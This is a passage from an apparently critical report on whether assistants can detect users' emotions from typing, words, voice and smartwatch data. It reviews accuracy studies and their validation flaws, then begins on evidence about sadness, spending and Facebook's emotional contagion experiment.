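In their survey, Shadman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Qi, Jia and Gao that identified typists' emotions with 78.31% accuracy. The experimenters played a standard set of recorded sounds to evoke emotions, and people entered a password on keys that measured pressure as well as timing. A random forest then classified each entry as happiness, fear, sadness or disgust. If the four were equally common, guessing would score 25%, so this is a strong result. But Shadman and colleagues don't report how many people took part or whether the model was tested on new typists. A password is also the same every time, which removes most of the ordinary variation in typing, and ordinary keyboards don't measure pressure.

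The 84% figure, which Unni and colleagues report, comes from work by Epp and colleagues, who compared people's typing rhythm on a standard keyboard with their own reports of how they felt. It applies to anger and excitement. Their classifiers for confidence, hesitance, nervousness, relaxation, sadness and tiredness distinguished two levels of each state with 77% to 88% accuracy. Guessing between two levels scores at least 50%, so these results are less impressive than they seem. Unni and colleagues do not give the number of typists here either.

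Even if the 84% were both the sensitivity and the specificity, and held up for new users in daily life, the assistant would not be reliable. If 10% of users were angry at a given moment, only 37% of those it flagged as angry would actually be angry.

Unni and colleagues also ran their own test and found little correlation between typing rhythm and heart rate variability. The test had only two participants, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

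### What happens in daily life

*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful study for judging the assistant because it tested typing rhythm, typed words, tone of voice and spoken words on the same people. Up to ten times a day for two weeks, 60 young Dutch speakers used their phones to rate their valence, arousal, anger, anxiety, sadness, stress and happiness from 0 to 100. A special keyboard recorded what they typed and how they typed it. The researchers matched each set of ratings with everything the person typed in the half hour before and the half hour after.

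The typing features that correlated with emotion had correlations between 0.05 and 0.10, so even the strongest accounted for only about 1% of the variation in emotion. People typed slightly less when they were happy and slightly more when they were angry, and they held keys down for slightly less time when their arousal was high. No typing feature correlated significantly with anxiety, sadness or stress, the states that matter most for the assistant.

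Combining the features did not help much. The models built on typing rhythm explained between 0% and 1% of the variation in people's ratings, even though the test favored them. The researchers split the data at random by observation rather than by person, so the models were trained on data from the same people they were tested on and could fit a separate relationship for each. They would probably have done no better on new people.

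Short and colleagues found something similar in a much larger and older group. The correlation between changes in a person's symptoms and changes in their typing was at most 0.10. The two studies support each other only loosely, because this one measured symptoms such as pain, poor sleep and mental fatigue rather than passing emotions.

Neither study rules out a more accurate model. But anyone who claims 80% accuracy for ordinary users needs to explain why their result is higher than these, and the reason may well be that their test was easier.

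### Lasting illness and passing mood

A vendor may cite a larger body of research that uses phone keyboards to study depression and bipolar disorder. Much of this research is about whether a person has been ill for weeks or months, but the assistant's timed offer depends on whether the user is sad tonight. Most people who are sad on a given night don't have depression, and someone with depression can have a cheerful evening.

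Lasting conditions should also be easier to detect because a system can average more keystrokes. Suppose the gaps between a person's keystrokes vary by about 100 milliseconds, and being unwell lengthens them by 10 on average. The average of 25 gaps, roughly one short message, will be off by about 100/√25, or 20 milliseconds, which is more than the slowdown itself. The average of 2,500 gaps, collected over several days, will be off by only about 2 milliseconds. This assumes that the gaps vary independently, which isn't quite true of real typing, but collecting more still helps. In Short and colleagues' data, correlations between pain and slower typing were around 0.25 across people, but 0.10 or less for changes within a person.

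Even for illness, the findings are rather inconsistent. In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave 128 adults a phone keyboard called BiAffect for up to four weeks. Backspaces made up 16.5% of keypresses for people with mood disorders and 14.5% for healthy people, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers used a statistical model to sort people into groups with low, medium and high backspace rates. The medium group was more depressed than the low group, but the high group was not. The high group had more symptoms of mania, but it contained only nine people.

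The sorting also depended partly on the diagnoses, because the researchers chose the number of groups partly by how well the groups matched them. About half of the healthy participants fell into the medium group. The assistant's user, who typed "never mind, it's fine" and deleted half of it twice, used the backspace for about a third of her keypresses. That is more than the high group's average of 27%, but the group's rates came from whole days of typing, while hers comes from one message.

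Researchers disagree about whether depression slows typing. Braund and colleagues describe three earlier studies. One found slower typing in people with more severe depression, another found this only when following the same people over time, and a third found slightly faster typing in adolescents, though that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Their own study tested a popular explanation, that depression makes people physically slowed or restless, and found no significant association between these symptoms and typing. Appetite problems were associated with faster typing, but only barely, and nobody had predicted that from a theory of mood.

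Ren and colleagues found that no single feature of phone use, including typing, was linked with depression in the same direction across studies. Only 31 of the 74 studies reported results for individual features. A model could still work by combining features that are uninformative alone. But a model that recognises individual people instead of signs of depression would also be expected to score highly with such inconsistent features. Before trusting a high score, an examiner should check whether the same people appeared in training and testing.

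### Other reasons for slow typing

A user may be typing slowly because she is holding a cup of tea in one hand. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* (Viviani, Liso and Craighero, 2025) cites a study in which people typed about 50 words a minute with two thumbs and 36 with one. At those speeds, picking up the tea would slow her by more than a quarter, which could easily hide any effect of her mood.

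Changing the device or the grip causes similar problems. Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, warn that typing patterns learned on a phone may not apply to a tablet. In an experiment that Shadman and colleagues describe, software that recognised people by their typing had an error rate 86% higher when users changed how they held the phone. A change of grip can presumably also make a user seem sadder than she is to software that infers emotion from typing.

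Autocorrect interferes with the count of errors, because a user whose phone silently fixes her mistakes has less need to delete anything, however upset she is. Viviani and colleagues also report that people who used autocorrect typed faster on average, while those who used word prediction typed more slowly, perhaps because they stopped to look at the suggestions.

The task also affects how people type. Copying a sentence is mostly a matter of moving the fingers, but writing one also involves deciding what to say. Viviani and colleagues explain that long pauses can reflect planning or revision. A user who stops for ten seconds before replying to "what would you like to cook?" may only be thinking about what food they have.

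Fatigue is especially hard for the assistant to distinguish from sadness, because people are often both tired and sad late at night. If the training data contains many sad messages sent after midnight, the model may learn to detect the late hour rather than sadness. An examiner can check for this by comparing how the model reads sad and contented messages sent at the same hour.

Finally, normal typing speed varies from person to person. In Braund and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation between adolescents was 69 milliseconds, so plenty of them had a normal gap of 290 milliseconds, which is slower than the assistant's user on her bad night. Some of this variation comes from illness. Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore (2023), in *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker*, report that people with multiple sclerosis have longer gaps between keystrokes than healthy people.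 A classifier with one threshold for everyone could treat a person who normally types slowly as sad every day.

Comparing each user with her own past fixes that problem, but it doesn't help with new users, who have no past data, and it fails for a while whenever somebody buys a new phone. It also can't tell whether a user is typing differently because she is sad or because she is holding a cup of tea.

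### Inferring emotion from the words

The assistant can also infer emotions from what the user writes. This might work much better than inferring them from typing patterns, since "I've been crying all evening" is better evidence of how the user feels than frequent backspacing.

In Carlier and colleagues' study, typed words predicted people's ratings no better than typing rhythm did. The correlations were again between 0.05 and 0.10, and the models accounted for 0% to 1% of the variation in ratings. When people felt worse, they wrote slightly more and used "I" slightly more often. Spoken words did best, accounting for up to 10% of the variation in happiness, compared with at most 5% for tone of voice. Adding the typing data to the speech data did not improve the predictions.

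The gap between spoken and typed words probably comes mostly from what the words were about. Right after rating their feelings, participants were asked to record about a minute on what they had done and how it had made them feel. The typed words were whatever they wrote during the surrounding hour, such as messages arranging to meet a friend, and most of these presumably weren't about feelings. When a user confides in the assistant, her words resemble the recordings, but when she asks it to convert cups to grams, they may contain almost no information about her mood.

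The study also analysed text crudely, using software that counted words in categories such as positive emotion, anger or swearing. Such software would count "fine" as positive in "never mind, it's fine", though a friend would not read the message that way. A large language model, which is what the assistant runs on, can take account of negation, sarcasm and the previous ten messages. It should do better than a word count, perhaps much better, so Carlier and colleagues' figures should not be read as a limit on what it can infer.

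But a model can read a text well and still be wrong about the writer. "Never mind, it's fine" could come from someone who has given up on being understood or from someone who has just found her keys. Developers often test on emotional text that readers have labeled, which makes the task look easier than it is. The readers and the model see the same words, so they can agree and both be wrong about how the writer felt. Nahin and colleagues, whose work appears in Shadman and colleagues' survey, tested their text analysis on material from an international survey about what causes emotions. People answering a survey like that are trying to describe their feelings, which users of an assistant usually aren't.

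Nahin and colleagues also combined text with typing rhythm and reported better accuracy than with either alone. They accepted a result only when the two methods gave the same emotion. That is a sensible precaution, but an examiner should ask how often the methods disagreed, because a product still has to handle users whose results conflict.

So words are probably a better guide to emotion than typing rhythm when people write about how they feel, and neither is likely to help much when they don't. Simple word counts have not shown an advantage over rhythm in everyday typing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software can log rhythm without recording the text, which makes it attractive to companies. This may sound more private to users, but the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply to biometric data such as typing rhythm, not to the text itself.

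A company that claims its language model can tell how users feel could test the claim fairly cheaply. It would ask some consenting users to rate their mood at random moments, have the model estimate their mood from the messages they just wrote, and compare the two for users whose data the model had not seen before. It should run a word count and a typing classifier on the same messages, and also include a very simple baseline that uses only the time of day. If the language model is no more accurate than that baseline, it is not detecting much about how users feel.

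The company should then report the results separately for messages that mention feelings and messages that don't. If the model does well only on the first kind, it is mostly picking up what users have chosen to tell it. If it also does well on the second kind, such as requests to convert cups to grams, it is inferring things users never meant to reveal, and an examiner should take any adaptation based on those inferences more seriously.

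## Checking accuracy: voice and bodily signals

In voice mode, the assistant gets both a transcript and the audio of the user's speech. If she connects a smartwatch, it can also get her heart rate. People have less control over their voice and heart rate than over what they type, but both can change for reasons unrelated to emotion. Climbing stairs can raise a heart rate, and a cold can flatten a voice. An examiner therefore has to check emotion estimates based on these signals as carefully as those based on text.

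### What software measures in a voice

Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, very roughly 100 times a second in men and 200 in women. Loudness is the strength of the sound, and speaking rate is the number of syllables per second. Voice quality covers how breathy, rough or strained a voice sounds. One measure of it is jitter, the small difference in duration between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next.

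Sad people tend to speak more quietly, slowly and monotonously. Angry people tend to speak louder, faster and at a higher pitch, but so do delighted people. The sound of a voice is therefore a better guide to arousal than to valence. *Lessons Learnt* (Tzeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes this as widely recognised and adds that judging valence depends more on the words.

Engineers used to choose such features by hand and feed them to a fairly simple classifier. Vo, Hoang and Do (2026), in *SETEAB*, describe how neural networks largely replaced this approach, and how pretrained speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM followed. A pretrained model first learns from a huge number of recordings without emotion labels, for example by filling in masked stretches of sound. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of labelled clips. Halmai and Gosztolya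 (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, used a version of WavLM that had learned from more than 94,000 hours of speech, and fine-tuned it on about 100 hours.

These models generally score better than the older ones. But they are harder to examine because nobody chose the features, so the company may not know whether its model responds to the speaker's voice, her words or the echo in the room.

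### The 2025 challenge on natural speech

Most of the widely used collections of emotional speech feature actors performing scripted emotions, and *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained on them perform poorly in real conditions. In 2025, Interspeech, a speech research conference, ran a harder test using a collection of podcast clips from more than 2,000 speakers. Entrants had to sort 3,200 test clips into eight classes: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral.

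The organisers scored entries by macro-F1. To calculate it for one emotion, say sadness, take the share of clips the model called sad that really had that label (precision) and the share of sad clips that it found (recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the eight F1 scores, so fear counts as much as neutral, even though neutral clips were almost 26 times as common in the training data. This makes it hard to score well by favoring common emotions. The test set had equal numbers of each class, so a model that always predicted neutral would have an F1 of 0.22 for neutral and 0 for the other seven classes, for a macro-F1 of 0.03. Guessing at random would give about 0.125.

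The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned WavLM, scored 0.33. Dutta and colleagues came fourth out of 166 entries with 0.418. They had run out of time to train one part of their system, and when they finished it the score rose to 0.440, higher than any result then published from the challenge. This is much better than guessing, but a system at this level still misclassifies emotion in natural speech very often.

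A vendor could make the same performance sound much better by reporting only accuracy. Tzeng and colleagues tested one model on a larger set of clips from the collection, and its accuracy was 60.5% but its macro-F1 was only 0.355. It did well on the common emotions and badly on the rare ones. An examiner who hears "60% accurate" should ask for the score on each emotion, especially the one that triggers the adaptation.

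The challenge also had a task without classes, in which models estimated valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 7. Dominance is how much in control the speaker seems. The score for this task was the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none:

concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the model's estimates and the labels, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Consistently high estimates lower the concordance but don't affect the ordinary correlation. Suppose a model's estimates are always exactly one point too high, and the estimates and labels both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 1, but the concordance is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

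The baseline scored 0.670 for arousal, 0.653 for valence and 0.604 for dominance. Tzeng and colleagues had the highest valence score, 0.695. These scores look better than the class scores, partly because near misses count for something on a scale. An estimate of 3.2 for a valence of 3 is nearly right, whereas a prediction of "neutral" when the label is sadness is wrong.

The winning model judged valence poorly at the unpleasant end of the scale, where an assistant most needs accuracy. Its concordance was 0.449 for clips that listeners rated between 3 and 5, but only 0.055 for clips rated between 1 and 3. Concordance normally drops when a test covers only part of a scale, but these two ranges are equally wide, so that doesn't explain the difference between them. The model could tell pleasant speech from unpleasant speech fairly well, but it was nearly useless at telling mildly unhappy speakers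 from very unhappy ones.

### New recordings and new languages

Scores usually fall when a model is tested on recordings from a different source than its training data. Vo and colleagues trained models on one collection of emotional speech and tested them on another, for all twelve pairings of four collections. Their own model averaged 37.5% accuracy, and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 27.7%. The benchmark they followed appears to use four emotions for such comparisons, in which case guessing would score about 25%.

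After training on a collection called IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 scored 58% on other clips from IEMOCAP and between 23% and 31% on the other three collections. Vo and colleagues calculated the two kinds of score slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Each collection has its own microphones, speakers and labelling habits, and a model can learn those along with the emotions.

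A company with more varied training data would probably lose less accuracy than this, and the models in the comparison were small or fairly old. But recordings of its customers are in effect another dataset that the model wasn't trained on, with worse microphones and background noise such as a television. The company should therefore test on recordings from its own users, with their consent, and not rely on a benchmark score.

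Language matters too, though less for arousal. Halmai and Gosztolya adapted a model trained on English podcasts to Taiwanese Mandarin. With 10 hours of Mandarin, its concordance for arousal was 0.548, about the same as the 0.554 of a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. For valence, the adapted model needed 20 hours to match the Mandarin-only model, and both reached only 0.27. For dominance, neither exceeded 0.11.

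So valence was hard to detect in Mandarin even for a model trained on Mandarin. The researchers suspect this is because WavLM was pretrained mostly on English, though they say this would be hard to verify. Whatever the cause, a company that has tested its product only in English has little basis for claiming it can tell whether a Mandarin speaker is unhappy.

### What listeners' labels measure

All of these scores measure agreement with listeners. At least five people rated each clip in the English podcast collection, and its makers averaged the ratings to produce the labels. Neither group asked the speakers how they felt, so a model gets credit for answering "happiness" when a podcast host sounded cheerful but felt miserable.

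Listeners also disagree with one another. In the doctoral dissertation *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) explains that developers usually treat this disagreement as noise and keep a single consensus label. If three people hear sadness and two hear no particular emotion, the clip is labeled "sad". The challenge's eight-class task left out clips on which listeners reached no consensus, but a product has to respond to those too. Chou argues that the minority's ratings contain information, and found that models trained on everyone's ratings did better than those trained on majority labels.

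How sad someone sounds seems to be a poor guide to how sad they feel, since tone of voice explained so little of the speakers' own ratings in Carlier and colleagues' study.

Perceived emotion can still be the right target for some adaptations. A friend on the phone hears only the voice and the words, and most people would like a helpline to respond sensibly to an angry voice even if the caller is only pretending. A company can fairly claim that its product responds to how users sound, but if it claims to know how they feel, it needs to test that claim against what they say they feel.

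### Whether speech models hear tone or read the words

Dutta and colleagues built some models that received only audio and some that received only an automatic transcript. The table compares the best F1 score for each kind of model on their validation clips.

| Emotion | Best audio model | Best transcript model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.37 |
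| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Disgust | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Contempt | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Fear | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The audio models were clearly better than the transcript-only models at recognizing happiness and anger, which suggests that they use tone for those emotions. For sadness, the emotion that matters most to the assistant's timed offer, the transcript-only models did almost as well. They did better than the audio models on fear, contempt and disgust, perhaps because these emotions were the rarest in the training data and the language models had already learned a good deal about how people talk when they are afraid.

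However, an audio model can pick up words as well as tone. The stronger of the two audio models was built from a speech recognition system and a large language model, so it was equipped to understand the sentence. When a smaller version was also given the transcript, its macro-F1 rose only from 0.339 to 0.354. Either the audio model had already understood most of the words or the words added little, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

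Tzeng and colleagues report that a model given only the transcript reached a concordance of 0.514 for valence but 0.324 for arousal, which fits the view that words carry valence.

The direct way to test whether a product uses tone of voice is to keep the words the same and change the tone, as the AOL reporter did by saying "I love you" with hostility. A company could run a more thorough test with a few hundred sentences, each spoken in several tones by several people. If the emotion estimates barely change between tones, the product is relying mostly on the words, and it has the same weakness as text-based estimates when the user is only asking how many grams are in a cup.

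### What a watch or an electrode measures

Heart rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. At 60 beats a minute, successive intervals might be 960, 1,030 and 990 milliseconds, mainly because the heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. This variation tends to shrink when the body prepares for effort, because the nerves that slow the heart at rest become less active.

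Skin conductance is how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin. Sweat increases it, and the sweat glands in the palms and fingers respond to the nerves that rouse the body. The signal has a level that drifts over minutes and peaks that last seconds. Stress often lowers skin temperature in the hands by narrowing blood vessels near the surface, but cooler air also lowers it.

These signals track arousal because they come from the system that gets the body ready to act. Fear and anger activate that system, but so do first dates and penalty shoot-outs, so a pulse alone can't show whether an experience is pleasant. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, point out that excitement can raise heart rate and reduce its variability, and that a watch may register both changes as stress.

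Consumer watches turn these measurements into a stress score. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes how the Garmin Vivosmart 4 does this. An optical sensor on the wrist detects the pulse, and a proprietary algorithm uses variability in the pulse to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. The watch gives no score when it detects that the wearer is moving.

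*Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* (Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas, 2026) notes that electrodes on the chest detect individual beats more reliably than optical sensors on the wrist. An error of a few milliseconds per beat hardly affects the average heart rate, but it matters a lot for measures based on the differences between beats.

### The impressive results for stress

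*The Performance of Wearable AI in Detecting Stress Among Students* (Abd-alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 accuracy estimates from six studies and found an average of 85.6%. The estimates ranged from 58% to 99%. I², the share of this variation due to real differences between the results rather than chance, was 98.8%, so the average is a very poor guide to the accuracy of any particular product.

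The average is also probably too high, because the reviewers took the best result for each algorithm in each study. Sensitivity and specificity, which came from a partly different set of studies, averaged 75.5% and 74.4%. At those rates, if 10% of users were stressed, only about a quarter of the people flagged would actually be stressed.

Average accuracy was 93.3% when the ground truth was the task that researchers had set, such as mental arithmetic or rest, but 70.6% when it was the students' own report. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues say this is to be expected because objective labels are more reliable. Another explanation is that a model can detect the sums without detecting the stress, because someone doing sums aloud in front of a panel breathes and moves differently from someone sitting quietly.

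The review can't show which of these explanations is right, because the studies differed in several ways at once. Accuracy was higher with electrodes than with wristbands, and higher in small datasets than in large ones. Models even appeared more accurate at separating three or more levels of stress (94.4%) than two (77.3%), though separating more levels should be harder. The high figures for electrodes and for three or more levels came from the same twelve estimates, all from studies that used the task as the label.

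### Why the figures shrink

Much of the research uses data from very few people. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students. Half of them (67) used the same public dataset, WESAD, which contains recordings of 12 men and 3 women. Many reports of high accuracy are therefore based on the same 15 people in the same laboratory.

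The way researchers divide such data into training and test sets can greatly inflate the results. Researchers usually cut a recording into overlapping windows. In the version of WESAD that Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas used, each window covered five minutes of heartbeats and the next began one beat later, so neighbouring windows were more than 99% identical. Splitting these windows at random puts near-copies of training windows in the test data. The model can then get the right answer by recognising the window, or at least the person.

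Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas measured the effect by keeping the model the same and changing only the split. Macro-F1 was 27 to 61 percentage points higher when the same people or neighbouring windows appeared in both the training and test data. The two researchers also describe an earlier test by the creators of SWELL-KW, a dataset of people doing office work under time pressure and interruptions. Accuracy in that test was 90.0% with a random split but 58.9% on a person who wasn't in the training data, which is lower than the 61.8% from always giving the most common answer.

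Their model still did better than chance when tested on one person at a time whose data had been held out of training. Its macro-F1 was 84.0% on WESAD and 55.1% on SWELL-KW, where guessing among the three classes would give about a third. The SWELL-KW score is probably the better guide to ordinary life, because participants in WESAD had to give a speech and do arithmetic in front of a panel, which is more intense than a busy afternoon of email.

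Poor data splits also make a model's confidence estimates less accurate. When the researchers tuned one model's confidence in the conventional way, its probabilities were off by an average of 25.6 percentage points. When they tuned it on people the model had not seen, the average error fell to 5.4 points. If an assistant offers a helpline number when the estimated probability of distress passes 60%, but the true probability at that score is only 35%, it will offer the number to people who are much less likely to be distressed than its designers intended.

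Testing on new people can still overstate a model's accuracy. *Baseline normalization choices inflate classification performance in wearable health monitoring* (Tognotti, Otesteanu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 52 people with a fear of spiders, who watched spider videos and then rested for five minutes. Researchers commonly adjust each person's signals by their own resting average because resting levels differ between people. One person's normal pulse may be 58 and another's 80. If the test includes the same resting minutes used to calculate that average, their adjusted values will almost automatically be close to zero, and the model can identify rest just by detecting values near zero.

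Accuracy was 89% to 93% with this overlap and 77% to 85% without it, even though the researchers kept training and test participants apart in both cases. An examiner who has confirmed that a test was subject-independent should therefore also ask which minutes were used for each person's baseline.

In the same experiment, detection was 4 to 7 percentage points worse when the analysis included later videos, presumably because people got used to the spiders. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for anxiety and rest, was 72% to 74% with ten-second windows and 78% to 79% with one-minute windows. A voice assistant would have to use windows closer to ten seconds to adjust its next sentence.

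Exercise is an even more basic problem. *Contextual discriminant validity in wearable stress research across activity and datasets* (Chen, Tang and Zhou, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 46 people played either a calm exploration game or a stressful survival game while sitting still or cycling. Cycling at 24 kilometres an hour raised heart rate by 9.1 beats a minute. The stressful game raised it by 1.7, a difference that could be due to chance. One measure of heart rate variability rose slightly with the stressful game, although stress is usually expected to lower it.

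Chen and colleagues then trained a simple model on average skin conductance and skin temperature. They measured how often it would rank a randomly chosen stressful period above a randomly chosen calm one, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 51% on each of two datasets, and 46% to 47% when trained on one and tested on the other. In the second dataset, participants had rated the stressful task well above their resting state, so there was stress to detect. Short peaks in skin conductance may contain more information, but a company that relies on averages would have trouble detecting stress.

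A watch that pauses its score during movement avoids the worst errors from mistaking exertion for emotion. It can still make that mistake in the ten minutes after the wearer climbs stairs, when she is sitting down but her heart rate is still settling.

### What smartwatches show in daily life

The best evidence from everyday life comes from a study in Leiden, the Netherlands. Siepe and colleagues gave students a Garmin watch for 85 days and asked them four times a day to rate statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. For the 730 students with enough data, they compared the ratings with the watch's stress score in the half hour around each answer.

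Each extra point of reported stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch's 100-point scale, so a report of "very much" went with a score about 3 points higher than a report of "not at all". Time of day made a much larger difference, with scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. When the researchers left time of day out of the model, reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's score.

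The watch's readings matched students' own reports better for sleep than for tiredness or stress. When students said they had slept better than usual, the watch also recorded longer sleep, by about 20 minutes for each point on their rating. On a standardised scale, where 1 would be a perfect match, the association was 0.26 for sleep, 0.08 for tiredness and 0.03 for stress. The tiredness comparison used Garmin's "body battery", a score for how much energy the wearer has left.

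Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. The watch may detect arousal of any kind, and the body's response to stress may differ from what people mean by the word. The scores are also oddly distributed, with more than half of all readings at 25 or below, the range Garmin labels as rest, and a cluster at exactly 25. The researchers suspect that Garmin may be trying to avoid telling its customers too often that they are stressed.

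The students rated their stress by answering a single question, which is a rough measure, and most were not very stressed, with an average rating of 2.4. The study also excluded people who had moderate or severe depression at the start, so it provides little evidence of how the watch would perform for them. Despite these limits, Leiden University (2025) quotes the conclusion that the watch's stress data is "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

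In a smaller Dutch study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee and colleagues followed 95 students for 28 days and asked about their emotions five times a day. The Garmin score was higher when students felt fairly strong positive emotions, and lower the more calm or relaxed they felt. It was not associated with negative emotions. The researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading. If the assistant relied on this score to decide when to slow its voice and offer comfort, it might do so when the user had just received good news.

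Other studies are somewhat more favorable to the sensors. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that plain heart rate had the strongest association with reported stress and that Garmin's score added only marginal predictive value. *Can heart rate variability data from the Apple Watch electrocardiogram quantify stress?*, a pilot study, found correlations that were statistically significant but weak. The sensors apparently pick up something related to stress, but the evidence does not support using a watch to decide whether a particular person is stressed at a particular moment.

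### Comparing the four signals

The table compares the signals as a company might use them on someone going about an ordinary day.

| Signal | What it reveals best | When it works best | What misleads it | Evidence from daily life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing rhythm | Possibly lasting illness; barely a passing mood | Weeks of data from one person on one device | Grip, device, tiredness, autocorrect | Explained at most 1% of the variation in emotion |
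| Written words | Valence, and often the reason for it | The user is writing about her feelings | Errands, irony, politeness | Word counts explained at most 1%; language models may do much better |
| Voice | Arousal from the sound, valence mostly from the words | Clear audio, in a language and setting like the training data | Noise, illness, a cheerful manner | Tone explained at most 5% of the variation in happiness, and spoken words at most 10% |
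| Bodily signals | Arousal, and sleep | The wearer is sitting still and the system knows her normal values | Exercise, excitement, time of day | Reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in a watch's score |

The percentages come from different studies, and the spoken words were answers to a question about feelings, so this is only a rough ranking. Still, it is reasonable to treat what people choose to say about their feelings as the best evidence, and the signals they give off unintentionally as much weaker. Covert adaptation depends on these weaker signals whenever the user has not mentioned how she feels.

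### Personal models and combined signals

A company could reply that these results come from general models, and that its product learns each user's patterns. This is a good argument. In the spider experiment, adjusting signals to each person's own baseline improved balanced accuracy by 11% to 18%. The Leiden data support the argument more strongly, because the relationship between reported stress and the watch's score varied so much between students. If it varied as the study's statistical model assumes, it was reversed for about a third of them. A single rule for everyone would get those students' stress backwards, while a personal model could learn the reversed relationship.

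To train a personal model, though, the company needs labels for how the user felt on a few dozen occasions, and the straightforward way to get them is to ask her. If it asks regularly, she will have at least some idea that it is tracking her mood. A company that wants to avoid asking will be tempted to use her engagement as the label instead, which trains the system to learn which of her signals predict that she will stay engaged.

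Combining signals can also improve accuracy, especially when one provides information that another lacks. A fast pulse shows that a user is aroused but not whether she is pleased, though her words may indicate that. A motion sensor can show that she has just been running, which also raises the pulse. Dutta and colleagues combined five models by voting (two used audio, two used transcripts and one used both), which raised macro-F1 on the challenge's test from 0.353 for the best single model to 0.440. Tognotti and colleagues cite a study of the same spider recordings in which adding breathing to heart activity and skin conductance raised accuracy from 78% to 85%.

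The benefit of combining signals depends on their errors being different. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users are distressed, and a flat voice and a slow reply are each three times as common among them as among other users. Either sign alone raises the probability of distress to 25%. If the signs are independent within each group, both together raise it to 50%. But tiredness can cause both, so the second sign may add almost nothing. A system that treats them as independent would then estimate 50% when the probability is still about 25%.

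A combined system also has to work when some of its signals are missing. In the Leiden study, a typical student's watch gave no usable stress reading on 42% of occasions, even though the student had agreed to wear it. A product tested with every signal present will often run with fewer, so the company should report its accuracy for the combinations of signals that users have.

The company should also report how accuracy changes when it removes each signal in turn. Watch data may add as little to a good language model as typing data added to speech in Carlier and colleagues' study. If accuracy stays the same without the heart rate data, the company has no good reason to collect it.

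## Measuring whether emotional adaptation changes what users do

An assistant that often misreads its users can still change what they do, and one that reads them well might change nothing. To find out, researchers have to run experiments on users rather than tests of the classifier. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Do people decide differently when they are sad, angry or anxious?
- Do emotional tactics, such as a guilt trip, change behaviour?
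- Does matching a tactic to an inferred emotion work better than using the same tactic on everybody?

Researchers have directly tested how emotions and persuasive tactics each affect behavior, sometimes with real money. They have barely tested whether matching the tactic to a person's emotion makes it more effective, although matching is the reason to estimate emotions. A vendor who cites research on guilt trips to sell emotion-aware software is citing evidence about a tactic, not about matching tactics to emotions.

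### Sadness, spending and impatience

The timed offer relies on sad people buying more readily, and some laboratory evidence suggests that they do. In *Misery Is Not Miserly* (2008), Cryder, Lerner and colleagues showed 33 people either a sad film clip or a neutral one, then measured how much they would pay for a water bottle. The sad group would pay $2.11 on average and the neutral group $0.56. Sadness had this effect only when people were focused on themselves, as someone confiding in an assistant at one in the morning might well be.

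A sample of 33 is too small to estimate the size of such an effect precisely. *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004), an earlier and larger experiment, found an effect in the same direction, with sad people willing to pay more for a set of highlighter pens.

Sadness also seems to make people impatient. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Li and Weber offered people a choice between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money immediately than the typical neutral participant. Disgust had no such effect, so a system that detects only that an emotion is negative could not reliably identify the users who are more impatient.

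Because these experiments assigned the sad film at random, they can show that sadness caused the difference. But Lerner worked on all three, the purchases were trivial, and watching a sad clip is different from having a bad week. The direction of the effect is plausible, but an examiner would want large, independent replications before estimating its size for a subscription.

### The Facebook experiment

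Facebook ran the largest experiment on software and emotion, published in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, showing some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones.

People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. The researchers could detect it only because the sample was so big.

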